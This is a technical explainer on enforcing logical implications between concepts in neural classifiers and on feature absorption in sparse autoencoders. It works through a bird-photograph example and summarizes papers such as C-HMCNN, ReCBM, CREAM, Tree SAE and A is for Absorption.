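The guarantee requires both components to use the same threshold. In *Multi-Label Classification Neural Networks with Hard Logical Constraints*, Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz (2021) distinguish scores in the wrong order from a broken implication. If the first component scores 0.9 and the one it implies scores 0.6, the scores are in the wrong order, but at a threshold of 0.5 both components count as present and the implication holds. With separate thresholds, the implication can fail even when the scores are in the right order. This happens if both components score 0.9, which is enough for the first but below a threshold of 0.95 for "bill visible".

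Consistent components can still be wrong. Photograph 5 scores 0.31 for "yellow bill", so at a threshold of 0.3 it counts as showing a yellow bill even though the bill is hidden. The layer raises "bill visible" to 0.31 as well, which satisfies the implication but makes both components wrong. The implication would also hold if the layer lowered "yellow bill" to the score of "bill visible", which would be the right correction here. Lowering "yellow bill" can also change the predicted species by stopping Rule 1 from firing, whereas raising "bill visible" never changes a prediction because neither decision rule contains it.

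### Changing the loss to match

The usual training loss for yes-or-no labels, cross-entropy, is −ln(score) for a component that is present and −ln(1 − score) for one that is absent. It works badly with the new layer. Suppose the photograph in the example shows a black bill, so "yellow bill" should be 0 and "bill visible" should be 1. The layer has replaced the 0.3 with 0.9, and the loss is

−ln(1 − 0.9) − ln(0.9).

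The original 0.3 no longer appears, so training does nothing to improve the "bill visible" detector. Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz therefore changed the loss. When an implied component is present, the loss takes the maximum only over components that are also present in the photograph. The yellow bill isn't, so the loss becomes

−ln(1 − 0.9) − ln(0.3).

Its derivative with respect to the 0.3 is −1/0.3, or about −3.3, so training raises that score. The table gives the size and direction of the push on each original score:

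| What the photograph shows | Ordinary loss: yellow bill | Ordinary loss: bill visible | Changed loss: yellow bill | Changed loss: bill visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a yellow bill | up 2.2 | 0 | up 2.2 | 0 |
| a black bill | down 8.9 | 0 | down 10 | up 3.3 |
| no bill | down 20 | 0 | down 20 | 0 |

With other scores, training on the ordinary loss changes a score in the wrong direction. In Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz's example, the lower label scores 0.3 and should be 0, while the upper label scores 0.1 and should be 1. The derivative for the lower label is 1/0.7 − 1/0.3, or about −1.9, so training raises its score when it should fall. If a wrongly predicted component implies n others that are present, and scores higher than all of them, training raises its score whenever it is below n/(n + 1). With ten implied components, this limit is 0.91, so even a score of 0.9 would rise.

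In the top row of the table, where the bill is yellow, neither loss trains the "bill visible" detector, because the yellow-bill score already stands in for it. Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz call this delegation and measured it on points in a square. The lower label covered a small rectangle, and the upper label covered that rectangle and a larger one. The upper label's own detector relied on the lower label's detector for all the points in the small rectangle when the two rectangles were apart, but for none of them when the small rectangle lay inside the large one. A "bill visible" detector could similarly learn to respond only to bills that aren't yellow. The layer's output would still be right, but someone who inspected the detector itself would find that it missed yellow bills.

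C-HMCNN scored best on 17 of 20 data sets, which had between 46 and 4,166 labels each and mostly concerned gene function. Scores are areas under the precision-recall curve, where a perfect model gets 1. Many margins were small, such as 0.255 against 0.252 on one gene data set, though on images of microalgae the scores were 0.758 and 0.530. The figures for the strongest competitor came from its own paper. On eight of the gene data sets, correcting an ordinary network's output after training gave an average of 0.225. Training with the layer in place raised this to 0.237, and the changed loss raised it to 0.241. The changed loss improved reliability more in a test with nine overlapping labels, where the worst of ten runs scored 0.964 with it and 0.871 without.

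The 2021 version allows several conditions and negation in the "if" part, as in "abdomen AND NOT middle abdomen AND NOT upper abdomen implies lower abdomen". It requires that no label depend, even indirectly, on its own absence. This guarantees exactly one smallest set of labels to add, which can be found in time proportional to the number of rules. The "then" part is always a label that must be present, so the format cannot express "yellow bill implies NOT black bill".

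### Rewarding the implication during training

The alternative to a fixed layer is an extra term in the loss, which needs a soft version of "implies" in the same way that a trainable conjunction needs a soft AND. The version in LogicCBM's gates, 1 − a + ac, is called the Reichenbach implication, where a is the score of the "if" part and c the score of the "then" part. For the example, with a = 0.9 and c = 0.3, it equals 1 − 0.9 + 0.27 = 0.37. Training tries to raise this value, and its derivatives determine how:

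- with respect to c, the derivative is a = 0.9, so "bill visible" goes up;
- with respect to a, the derivative is −(1 − c) = −0.7, so "yellow bill" goes down.

If training could adjust the scores directly, a step size of 0.1 would move "bill visible" to 0.39 and "yellow bill" to 0.83, raising the implication's value to about 0.49. As in ordinary reasoning, training raises "bill visible" more strongly when the yellow bill is more certain, and lowers "yellow bill" more strongly when it is more certain that no bill is visible.

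Other soft implications divide the correction differently:

| Implication | Formula | Value at 0.9 and 0.3 | Push on "bill visible" | Push on "yellow bill" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reichenbach | 1 − a + ac | 0.37 | up 0.9 | down 0.7 |
| Łukasiewicz | min(1 − a + c, 1) | 0.4 | up 1 | down 1 |
| Gödel | 1 if a ≤ c, otherwise c | 0.3 | up 1 | 0 |

The Łukasiewicz version always corrects both scores equally, and the Gödel version never lowers the "if" part. With a = 0.1 and c = 0, the Gödel version still raises c at full strength, even though the scores indicate that both components are almost certainly absent.

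Long training with the Reichenbach implication raises "bill visible" but also substantially lowers "yellow bill", the evidence for it. Small training steps keep a² − (1 − c)² constant, where a is the value of "yellow bill" and c is the value of "bill visible". In the example, this quantity is 0.81 − 0.49 = 0.32, so by the time "bill visible" reaches 1, "yellow bill" has fallen from 0.9 to the square root of 0.32, or about 0.57.

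### The raven problem

If a model reports a raven that isn't black, it violates the rule "ravens are black". *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Implications* (van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen, 2020) describes four possible responses: the object could be a black raven, neither black nor a raven, black but not a raven, or a real exception to the rule. Most objects are neither black nor ravens, so the best guess is usually that the object isn't a raven.

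The same imbalance affects training. Suppose 1,000 objects score 0.1 for both parts of an implication, and ten objects score 0.9 for the "if" part and 0.3 for the "then" part. With Reichenbach, the gradient magnitudes add up to 1,000 × 0.9 + 10 × 0.7 = 907 for the "if" part and 1,000 × 0.1 + 10 × 0.9 = 109 for the "then" part. Nearly 90% of the correction lowers the "if" part, mostly for objects where its score was already low. This problem is related to the raven paradox in philosophy, which asks whether seeing a white shoe supports the claim that all ravens are black.

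"Yellow bill implies bill visible" has less of this imbalance than the raven rule because most bird photographs show the bill. When "yellow bill" scores 0.1 and "bill visible" scores 0.9, the push on each score is only 0.1. The imbalance is worst when both parts are rare. But a "yellow bill" detector that always outputs 0 satisfies the implication perfectly in every case, so the extra term is useful only alongside labels or another source of information.

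van Krieken and colleagues measured the effect on handwritten digits in *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators*. The network had labels for 1% of the images and rules for the rest, such as "if both images show a zero, they show the same digit" and "if one image shows a zero and both show the same digit, the other shows a zero too".

| Implication in the loss | Digit accuracy | Share of the gradient that reaches the "then" part | Share of it that is correct | Share of the "if" gradient that is correct |
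|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (labels only) | 95.2% | – | – | – |
| Reichenbach | 96.3% | 9% | 73% | 98% |
| Łukasiewicz | 96.0% | 50% | 7% | 93% |
| Gödel | 90.5% | 100% | 5% | – |

Only 9% of Reichenbach's gradient reached the "then" part, close to the 11% in the invented example. The other 91% lowers the "if" part, and removing it doesn't help. When the implication is violated, the Gödel version raises the "then" part exactly as the Łukasiewicz version does but doesn't lower the "if" part, and it did worse than using no rules at all. Lowering the "if" part teaches the network only a little each time, but it is nearly always correct. A rule with the digits in the "if" part worked better by itself than one with the digits in the "then" part, although it gave the network no new positive examples of any digit.

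Van Krieken and colleagues propose two remedies that reduce the gradient from cases where the implication already nearly holds. One passes the Reichenbach value through an S-shaped curve. With their usual settings, the curve multiplies the gradient by about 1.7 at a truth value of 0.37 and by 0.22 at 0.91, the value for an object that scores 0.1 on both the "if" and "then" parts. The "then" part's share of the gradient rose from 9% to 14%, and accuracy stayed at 96.3%. With a simpler training algorithm, the curved version reached 97.3%, the best result of any implication on these rules.

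The other remedy changes how the loss combines the objects. Under a root-mean-square error, each object's gradient is proportional to how far its implication is from true. An object with an "if" value of 0.9 and a "then" value of 0.3 is 0.63 away, while one with both values at 0.1 is 0.09 away, so the violated case counts seven times as much. Together with the S-shaped curve, this raised the "then" part's share of the gradient to 46%. Accuracy was 96.2%, no better than before, and only 72% of the "if" gradient was correct. An even split between the two parts therefore isn't a good target in itself.

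A loss term also does not guarantee that the implication will hold for new photographs. After training, a score of 0.9 for "yellow bill" with 0.3 for "bill visible" may be rare, but only a constraint in the network makes it impossible. However, the loss term can lower a mistaken "yellow bill" score as well as raise the "bill visible" score, and it can use unlabeled photographs.

### Learning which components are related

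So far, a person has supplied the implications. The 112 attributes usually used with CUB form 12,432 ordered pairs, which is a lot to check by hand. *ReCBM* (Sui, Li and colleagues, 2026) learns the relations instead. It keeps three tables, each with a strength between 0 and 1 for every pair of concepts. The tables cover co-occurrence (the two concepts tend to have the same value), implication (one supports the other), and exclusion (the two are rarely present together).

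The starting strengths come from counts in the training data. An implication's starting strength depends on how much rarer its counterexamples are than they would be if the two concepts were unrelated. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 photographs show a yellow bill and 900 show any bill. If the concepts were unrelated, about 1,000 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 20 photographs would show a yellow bill and no visible bill. If there are none, ReCBM's formula gives the implication a strength of about 0.65. The strength is below 1 because the formula allows for chance and gives less weight to small expected counts. Training then adjusts the strengths.

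ReCBM uses the relations to correct doubtful concept values. Each concept has a score and an uncertainty, and concepts with less uncertainty influence their neighbors more. Suppose "yellow bill" has no uncertainty, it implies "bill visible" with a strength of 1, and no other relation matters. The evidence for "bill visible" is then 0.9 and the evidence against it is 0.1, which together suggest a score of 0.9. If we leave out the learned step size and the gate that protects concepts from unnecessary changes, the first step moves the score halfway there, from 0.3 to 0.6. ReCBM repeats this five or ten times.

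The same formula can lower the score of the "then" part when the "if" part is absent. Suppose a bird has a black bill in plain view, with scores of 0.1 for "yellow bill" and 0.9 for "bill visible". The evidence in favor is 0.1 and the evidence against is 0.9, so the first step lowers "bill visible" from 0.9 to 0.5. A logical implication places no constraint on the "then" part when the "if" part is false. ReCBM's gates and other relations may prevent this mistake in practice, but its "implication" works more like a one-way correlation.

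Sui and colleagues tested ReCBM by replacing concept values with a neutral 0.5 (missing) or with the opposite of the model's prediction (reversed). Averaged over three data sets and all levels of damage, its concept accuracy was 86.6% with missing values and 76.0% with reversed ones, while the best results among five other models were 64.7% and 56.4%. However, they set the uncertainty of every damaged value to the maximum, which showed ReCBM where the errors were. The test therefore matches cases where a person can see that a detector is unreliable but doesn't know the right value, and it is much easier than finding a detector's confident mistakes.

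The results on CUB with half the values damaged separate the contributions of the relations:

| Version of ReCBM | Reversed values: concepts | Reversed values: species | Missing values: concepts | Missing values: species |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| complete | 87.7% | 40.1% | 91.5% | 67.3% |
| without implication | 85.8% | 38.6% | 90.0% | 65.7% |
| without co-occurrence | 84.5% | 28.7% | 90.2% | 67.2% |
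| without any relations | 50.0% | 0.1% | 58.0% | 66.2% |
| with relations but no gates | 74.5% | 0.3% | 86.2% | 16.6% |

Implications added less than two percentage points on birds. They helped more on white blood cells, where removing them lowered concept accuracy from 80.1% to 72.9% when values were reversed. When bird concepts were missing, the relations restored many of their values but hardly helped to identify the species.

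### Restricting or ordering what the concepts can use

A person may know which concepts should affect each other without knowing an exact rule. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) introduces CREAM, which takes this knowledge as a graph with arrows between concepts and from concepts to classes. CREAM gives each concept its own block of numbers from the image network. A concept's score can depend only on its own block and the blocks of concepts with arrows leading to it, because CREAM sets the remaining connections to zero.

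An arrow in CREAM's graph permits an influence but doesn't determine its direction or size. Even if the graph links "bill visible" and "yellow bill", CREAM can output 0.3 for the first and 0.9 for the second. CREAM does enforce one logical relation, mutual exclusion. The scores of concepts in an exclusive group add up to 1, so "yellow bill" and "black bill" can't both exceed 0.5.

The restrictions work well against leakage. On a set of clothing images, eight concepts such as "tops" and "shoes" don't fully determine the type of garment, and a classifier that receives their true values reaches only 60% accuracy. An ordinary concept bottleneck reached 91.2%, a clear sign of leakage, while CREAM reached 57.1%. Restricting which concepts each class could use was enough to remove the leakage. The arrows between concepts alone had little effect, leaving accuracy at 90.3%, and adding exclusive groups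 lowered it to 67.6%.

CREAM can recover the lost accuracy through a side channel that lets information bypass the concepts. This raised accuracy on the clothing images to 92.4%, close to the black-box model's 92.7%, but the label then no longer depends only on the concepts. On CUB, the complete CREAM's species accuracy was 72.9%, slightly lower than the ordinary bottleneck's 73.8%, but its concept accuracy was higher, at 86.8% compared with 80.9%.

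Structure can also come from a table of which classes have which attributes. *Formal Concept Lattices are Good Semantic Scaffolds for Concept-Based Learning* (Vemuri, Adhikari and colleagues, 2026) uses such a table to order attributes from general to specific. A formal concept pairs a set of classes with a set of attributes, where the attributes are exactly those that all the classes share, and the classes are exactly those that have all the attributes. For example, {dog, cat, tiger} goes with {animal, vertebrate}, and {cat, tiger} goes with {animal, vertebrate, feline}. These concepts form a lattice, a partially ordered structure in which narrowing the set of classes adds attributes. The table also gives implications. Every class with "feline" also has "vertebrate", so "feline implies vertebrate" holds for these animals.

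The lattice determines where in the network each set of attributes is learned. Vemuri and colleagues group each block's activations into as many clusters as there are classes, then calculate the average number of different classes per cluster. This average falls in later blocks as the network separates the classes. They assign each level of the lattice to the earliest block whose average is no higher than the level's own average number of classes. If a level averages four classes and the blocks average 7, 5, 3 and 1.5, the level goes to the third block. That block learns to predict the level's attributes and a group of possible classes, which later blocks narrow down. The ordering is imposed through the training losses, so it lacks the kind of guarantee that C-HMCNN's final layer provides.

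This method could not discover "yellow bill implies bill visible" because a table of species and attributes does not record whether the bill is visible, which depends on the photograph.

### What exceptions reveal about an implication

The strongest implications that ReCBM learned from CUB were "yellow forehead implies bill shorter than head" (0.919) and "yellow forehead implies perching-like shape" (0.913). These may describe the birds in the data set well, but a bird with a yellow forehead need not have a short bill. For white blood cells, two implications tied for the highest strength at 0.928: "coarse granules implies granularity", which is true by definition, and "multilobed nucleus implies granularity", which is a fact about the cells in the sample. An implication's strength alone therefore doesn't show which kind it is.

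If a photograph scores high for "yellow bill" and low for "bill visible", at least one detector or label must be wrong, because a yellow bill can't appear in a photograph without a bill. Enforcing the implication is reasonable here, although someone still has to decide which score to change. But if the rule is that a yellow forehead implies a short bill, a bird with a yellow forehead and a long bill may be one that the training data didn't include. If C-HMCNN's layer enforced this rule on a bird that scored 0.9 for the forehead and 0.1 for a short bill, it would raise the second score to 0.9 and replace a correct observation with an error.

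A single real exception refutes a logical implication, but it only weakens a statistical one. In the example with 1,000 photographs, the starting strength in ReCBM falls gradually:

| Photographs with a yellow bill and no visible bill | Starting strength |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.65 |
| 1 | 0.57 |
| 5 | 0.33 |
| 20 | 0 |

This tolerance is useful with noisy labels, since one mislabeled photograph shouldn't erase a true relation, but it also means that a high strength can't serve as a premise in a proof. Even a count of zero exceptions may be an artifact of the labels, since CUB's species-level labels don't record how individual birds differ from the rest of their species.

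Neither kind of implication is a causal claim. On an artificial data set of computer logins, ReCBM recovered the relation "login succeeds implies password verified". The cause runs the other way, since verifying the password allows the login to succeed. CREAM's arrows can also run opposite to the implication or the cause. In its clothing graph, an arrow leads from "clothes" to "tops", although the implication is "tops implies clothes". In its face graph, arrows lead from "high cheekbones" and other features to "smiling", although smiling lifts the cheeks. Kalampalikis and colleagues say that they make no causal assumptions and use causality only as an analogy.

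Changing a component inside a model shows what causes what in the model, which may differ from what causes what in the world. In C-HMCNN, lowering the "yellow bill" score from 0.9 to 0.1 also lowers the "bill visible" score from 0.9 to 0.3, but painting a real bird's yellow bill black would leave the bill just as visible.

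## When discovered features hide an implication

A long-billed bird with a yellow forehead is a real exception to a rule about birds, but a sparse autoencoder can also produce apparent exceptions to an implication that always holds. The word "short" always starts with S, yet an autoencoder's "starts with S" feature may stay off for that word while its "short" feature fires. This is called feature absorption, and it affects anyone who uses discovered features as components in rules.

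### Why the cheapest code drops the general feature

Suppose an image network represents a visible bill by adding a direction b to its activations, and the color yellow by adding a direction y. A photograph of a yellow bill then produces b + y. Two codes reconstruct it perfectly:

| Code | "Bill visible" fires on | and adds | "Yellow bill" fires on | and adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| without absorption | every visible bill | b | yellow bills | y |
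| with absorption | visible bills that aren't yellow | b | yellow bills | b + y |

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 photographs, 900 show a bill, and 200 of those bills are yellow. Without absorption, the two features fire 900 + 200 = 1,100 times. With absorption, the bill feature doesn't fire on yellow bills, so the total falls to 700 + 200 = 900. Training penalizes activation, so it favors absorption, even though the rule "yellow bill implies bill visible" is then false for every yellow bill.

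Training can also reach this code in small steps, as Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, proved. Let δ be the degree of absorption, from 0 to 1, so that "bill visible" fires at a strength of 1 − δ on yellow bills. The average penalty per photograph is

0.2 × (2 − δ) + 0.7,

which falls steadily from 1.1 to 0.9 while the reconstruction stays perfect. The slope is −0.2, the share of photographs with a yellow bill, so a common specific feature creates more pressure than a rare one. Top-K autoencoders don't need this penalty, but absorption still helps them because it frees one of the k places for another feature.

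Chanin and colleagues confirmed this on artificial data with four known features. The autoencoder recovered all four when they occurred independently. But when one feature occurred only alongside a second, more general one, the autoencoder's version of the general feature stopped firing on cases where both were present.

Absorption can also be partial. When the general feature's true strength varied, its detector fired at only 0.22 on a case with both features where that strength was 1, and not at all on one where it was 0.75. Absorption can happen even when the implication has exceptions. When the specific feature occurred without the general one 5% of the time, the general detector fired at 0.67 instead of 1 on cases with both features.

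### The first-letter experiment

To look for absorption in a real language model, Chanin and colleagues needed a general property with a known answer for every case, so they chose the first letter of a word. They gave Gemma-2-2B a few worked examples, asked for the first letter of another word, and recorded the model's activations at that word. For each letter, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that detects the letter from the activations, and compared it with the features of published autoencoders.

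In one autoencoder, feature 6510 looked like a detector for "starts with S", with an F1 score of 0.81. But it didn't fire on "short". Feature 1085, which responds to variants of that word, fired instead. Its output pointed only about a fifth as strongly as feature 6510's in the probe's "starts with S" direction, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it supplied a similar amount of that information.

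The team then switched features off one at a time and measured how far the score for the right letter fell relative to the other letters. Switching off feature 1085 lowered this relative score by more than 6, while switching off any other feature lowered it by less than 0.5. After the team removed the "starts with S" direction from feature 1085, switching the feature off no longer had a significant effect. The model was therefore getting the first letter of "short" from the "short" feature.

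To count such cases, Chanin and colleagues used this procedure:

1. Find the main feature or features for a letter. A further feature counts as a main one if adding it raises the F1 score by more than 0.03.
2. Collect the words that the probe classifies correctly but on which every main feature is off.
3. Switch off the other features in turn. Count a word as absorbed if one feature has an effect at least 1.0 larger than any other and its output points at least slightly in the probe's direction.
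4. Divide the number of absorbed words by the number that the probe classifies correctly.

They found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including ones they trained on two other language models. It was more common in autoencoders with more features and in those with fewer features active at a time. No autoencoder feature matched the probe's accuracy.

The count is probably too low, because it leaves out words where the main feature fires weakly or several features together carry the letter information. The method also works only up to layer 17 of the model. After that, the model has already moved the letter information to the position where it produces its answer, so switching off a feature at the original word has little effect.

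### A measure that counts partial absorption

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, replaced the switching-off step with a calculation that works at every layer. They measure how much each active feature adds to the reconstruction in the probe's direction. If M is the main features' contribution and O is the contribution of the others, a word's score is

O / (O + M).

If "starts with S" contributes 1 and other features contribute 3, the score is 0.75. The original procedure would count this word as 0, because the main feature is on.

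The new score captures partial and shared absorption, but it no longer shows that the model uses the absorbing features. With the published settings, the score counts any other feature that contributes positively in the probe's direction, even if the overlap is accidental. The original measure probably understates absorption, while the new one may overstate it, and both test only spelling.

Zhang and colleagues examined 7,067 absorbing features in 31 autoencoders and found none that fired only where the general feature did. This follows partly from the definition, because an absorbing feature has to fire where the general one is off. Even so, a builder can't find absorption by searching for features that already satisfy the implication.

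### Why training can get stuck there

*A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) gives a different explanation, which doesn't depend on a penalty for activation. An autoencoder has an encoder, which determines which features fire, and a decoder, which turns them back into activations. At a partial minimum, changing either one alone can't reduce the reconstruction error as long as the same features fire on the same concepts, but changing both together might.

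Their example is a "dog" feature that should respond to four breeds. In the absorbed version, one feature responds only to border collies and the "dog" feature responds to the other three breeds. They prove that if an encoder can produce the unabsorbed pattern, it can also produce an absorbed version for at least one breed. A second theorem shows that there are partial minima at absorbed patterns. Because the theorem also covers the unabsorbed "dog" feature, the theory shows that training can end in absorption but doesn't establish that it will.

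The two explanations suggest different remedies. If training is stuck at a poor solution, a better training method should help. If absorption gives a lower training loss, a better method will only find it more reliably, so the objective has to change. Tang and colleagues propose feature anchoring, which ties some features to known directions during training. With anchoring, a Top-K autoencoder trained on artificial data recovered 87.6% of the remaining features, up from 84.9%. They didn't measure absorption separately, so the result doesn't show which explanation matters more.

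### HiPACE and the opposite kind of absorption

*HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses "absorption" for a case in which a shared feature replaces the specific ones. For example, a "fruit" feature might fire in place of "apple", "banana" and "pear". The paper calculates when this replacement lowers the loss, using the penalty for each active feature (λ), the number of specific concepts present (k), and the size of what distinguishes each concept from the shared direction (α).

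- Coding each concept separately reconstructs the input exactly and costs λk.
- Coding only the shared direction costs λ for one feature plus α²k for the lost details.

The costs are equal at

λ = α²k / (k − 1).

With three fruits and α² = 0.2, this boundary is λ = 0.3. At λ = 0.4, the shared feature has a lower loss than separate coding (1.0 against 1.2). At λ = 0.25, separate coding has the lower loss, at 0.75 against 0.85. When only one specific concept is present, the shared feature always has the higher loss, so the formula can't explain why "starts with S" stays off for "short".

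| | Absorption in the first-letter experiment | Absorption in HiPACE |
|---|---|---|
| Feature that stays off | the general one | the specific ones |
| Photograph 3, with a yellow, hooked bill | "bill visible" is off | "yellow bill" and "hooked bill" are off |
| "Yellow bill implies bill visible" | false | true, because "yellow bill" is off |
| Rules that fail | those that require "bill visible" | Rule 2, which requires "hooked bill" |

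On artificial data, the switch occurred within 15% of the predicted boundary in all 30 settings. This is weak evidence because the check compared the same two costs used to derive the formula. Trained Top-K autoencoders, a better test, came close to the prediction in 12 of 16 settings.

The evidence from a real language model, Pythia-160m, is less direct. The team's preregistered measure gave a correlation of +0.41, but the theory required a negative one. The team traced this to differences in family size and developed a new measure, which compares how well the autoencoder's output directions match a whole family with how well they match its individual members. They finalized this measure before testing it on new word families, where the correlations were −0.61 and −0.91 in two layers. Random groups of words did not reproduce these correlations. The results support a link between the formula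 and how autoencoders represent families, but the measure doesn't record which features fire, and a rule depends on that.

From here on, "absorption" again means that the general feature stays off.

### Autoencoders with general and specific levels

Matryoshka autoencoders change the training objective. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) puts the features in a fixed order and requires the first few to reconstruct the input without the rest. Progressively larger groups, up to the full set, must also reconstruct it. If "bill visible" is in the first group and "yellow bill" isn't, leaving "bill visible" off for yellow bills worsens the first group's reconstruction, which counteracts the incentive for absorption.

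Karvonen and colleagues compared seven designs in more than 200 autoencoders, and Matryoshka had the least absorption. As the number of features grew from about 4,000 to 65,000, absorption got worse in the other designs but only slightly worse in Matryoshka. Matryoshka's reconstructions were somewhat less accurate, and its advantage often disappeared when more than 200 features were active at a time. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that, even with Matryoshka's ordering, another training run may not find the same useful features. A builder who retrains the autoencoder may therefore have to rewrite the rules.

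*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) builds the implication into the network by assigning each specific feature a parent and letting the feature fire only if its parent fires. C-HMCNN enforced implications by raising the general component, whereas Tree SAE switches off the specific one. If "bill visible" misses a bill, "yellow bill" is switched off too, so the implication holds but Rule 1 fails.

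On GPT-2 small, an early language model, Tree SAE had about as little absorption as Matryoshka, and less when the autoencoder was small. Tree SAE also had many features that never fired. The guarantee covers only assigned pairs, so a feature elsewhere in the tree could still absorb "bill visible".

Two features can also fire together without being related in meaning. Cao and colleagues found that a feature for times, such as "today" and "morning", was always on when a feature for "Republican" and "Democrat" fired, though only weakly. Another feature, with no clear meaning, fired on 20% of all text and so appeared to be implied by many unrelated features. The team therefore also requires both features' outputs to point toward the specific concept. Some pairs in Tree SAE still fail this second condition.

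### Specific features that weaken the general one

Tree SAE's gate requires only that the parent's activation be above zero, so a weakly active "bill visible" feature would satisfy it, but a rule with a higher threshold could still fail. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) found that this weakening, which they call soft absorption, is common in autoencoders trained on images. Both features are on, but the general one tends to be weaker when the specific one is stronger.

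They tested six designs on the outputs of three image encoders. For each pair of features, they measured how often the general one was on when the specific one was, how often it was at least as strong, and whether their strengths rose together. Matryoshka designs reduced ordinary absorption but still showed the soft form. H-SAE, which has a built-in hierarchy, also showed the soft form, and many of its "specific" features were no more specific than their parents.

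A parent feature can be weaker than its child without being faulty. A photograph of an egg, for example, can give stronger evidence for "egg" than for "chicken", so Grandien and colleagues judge strengths over the whole data set. Their test also uses an easier set of pairs than a rule builder would face. For most designs, they identified parents and children by finding features that usually fire together, so pairs with severe absorption might be left out. A high score can also reflect a false implication. In one learned hierarchy, angels appeared under "birds", probably because they have wings.

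### How a rule fails, and how to catch it

The bird classifier's two decision rules don't contain "bill visible", so absorption of that feature breaks the component implications without changing the predictions. The predictions do change once a builder uses the feature in a rule. At a low threshold, photograph 5 counted as showing a yellow bill although the bill was hidden, so adding "bill visible" to Rule 1 would be a sensible precaution. The table shows what happens to the modified Rule 1 and two other invented rules if "yellow bill" and "hooked bill" have completely absorbed "bill visible".

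| Rule | Fires without absorption | Fires with absorption |
|---|---|---|
| yellow bill AND bill visible AND striped wing AND NOT red crown implies species A | photograph 1 | never, on any photograph |
| bill visible AND striped wing implies species C | photographs 1, 2 and 3 | none of the five |
| NOT bill visible implies "ask a person" | photograph 5 | all five |

A reader can't detect the problem from the printed rules. Someone who trusts "yellow bill implies bill visible" would call the added condition in the first rule redundant, but it stops the rule from ever firing. Looking at the photographs on which "bill visible" fires doesn't help either, because they all show bills.

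Overall accuracy can hide the problem too. In the set of 1,000 photographs, suppose that "bill visible" fires on all 700 bills that aren't yellow but on only 50 of the 200 yellow ones. It then detects 750 of 900 bills, or 83%, which may look acceptable for a learned detector. On yellow bills it detects only 25%. The following test would catch this:

1. List the implications that should hold because of what the words mean, such as "yellow bill implies bill visible". Don't select pairs by how often their features fire together.
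2. On photographs kept out of training, find those where the specific feature is on, and calculate the share where the general one is on too. Use the same thresholds as the rules, so that soft absorption also counts.
3. Check the violations by eye or against labels. If the bill is hidden, "yellow bill" is wrong. If it is in plain view, "bill visible" has missed it.
4. Compare the general feature's detection rate, and its average strength, on yellow bills and on other bills. A large gap points to absorption, whereas a similar rate on both suggests a detector that is weak in general.

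The last step is necessary because a missed case isn't always an absorbed one. Across the 31 autoencoders that Zhang and colleagues examined, the general feature's overall miss rate had a correlation of only 0.15 with the absorption rate. The correlation was 0.95 when they counted only the misses where another feature related to the same letter fired.

If the test finds absorption, the builder can replace "bill visible" in every rule with "bill visible OR yellow bill OR hooked bill". This works when a few known features account for the missed cases. In the first-letter data, though, each absorbing feature accounted for only about 1% of the words that the general feature missed, so a complete OR would need a very long list. If the builder has labels for the general property, training a detector for it directly is simpler, as Chanin and colleagues did with their probes.

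## Reading the rules out and proving properties of them

A trained rule layer is a table of weights between 0 and 1. To get readable rules from it, a builder has to decide which weights count and remove whatever has no effect. The Rule-based Representation Learner (RRL) is a convenient example because it already makes its predictions with exact rules. The read-out that Wang and colleagues describe for it amounts to four steps:

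1. Set every weight above 0.5 to 1 and the rest to 0. The literals with a weight of 1 form the rule.
2. Delete dead rules, whose value is the same for every input.
3. Remove redundant rules, which only repeat what other rules do.
4. List the remaining rules with their weights in the model's last layer, starting with the heaviest.

Suppose training on bird photographs has produced five candidate rules, and the model predicts species A when the weights of the rules that fire add up to more than 0.

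| Candidate | Largest weights before the cut | Rule after the cut | Weight for species A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yellow bill 0.9, striped wing 0.8, NOT red crown 0.7 | yellow bill AND striped wing AND NOT red crown | 2.1 |
| 2 | striped wing 0.9, hooked bill 0.8, bill visible 0.4 | hooked bill AND striped wing | 1.5 |
| 3 | red crown 0.7, striped wing 0.6, NOT red crown 0.6 | striped wing AND red crown AND NOT red crown | 0.9 |
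| 4 | hooked bill 0.9, striped wing 0.7, bill visible 0.6 | hooked bill AND striped wing AND bill visible | 0.8 |
| 5 | striped wing 0.4, bill visible 0.4 | no conditions | −1.0 |

Candidate 3 has contradictory conditions and can never fire, so the builder deletes it. Candidate 5 has no conditions and always fires, so its weight of −1.0 becomes a constant. If the model enforces "hooked bill implies bill visible", candidate 4 fires exactly when candidate 2 does, and the builder can merge the two into one rule with a weight of 1.5 + 0.8 = 2.3. Otherwise, candidate 4 has to stay on the list.

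This leaves Rule 1 with a weight of 2.1, Rule 2 with 2.3, and a constant of −1.0. The total is positive exactly when at least one rule fires, so the printed model is the toy classifier.

Deleting Candidate 3 is safe because no photograph can satisfy it. It would be quicker to delete every rule that never fired on the training photographs, but that could remove a rule that a new photograph would satisfy.

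### Measuring fidelity and size

Fidelity is the fraction of tested inputs on which the rules and the model give the same label. It is 100% by construction for a complete RRL read-out, but it can fall if the builder prints only the rules with the largest weights to save space.

Fidelity is easy to confuse with accuracy. Suppose a network mislabels only the first of ten photographs, and a set of rules mislabels only the second. Both are 90% accurate, but they agree on only eight photographs, so the fidelity is 80%.

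The usual measures of size are the number of rules and the number of literals per rule. Both depend on how the builder writes the rules down. For example, this formula has four literals:

(yellow bill OR hooked bill) AND (striped wing OR red crown)

Written as an OR of conjunctions, it needs one conjunction for every way of picking one literal from each bracket. That makes four conjunctions with two literals each, or eight literals. With n brackets there are 2^n conjunctions of n literals:

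| Two-way ORs joined by AND | Literals in this form | Conjunctions in DNF | Literals in DNF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| 5 | 10 | 32 | 160 |
| 10 | 20 | 1,024 | 10,240 |
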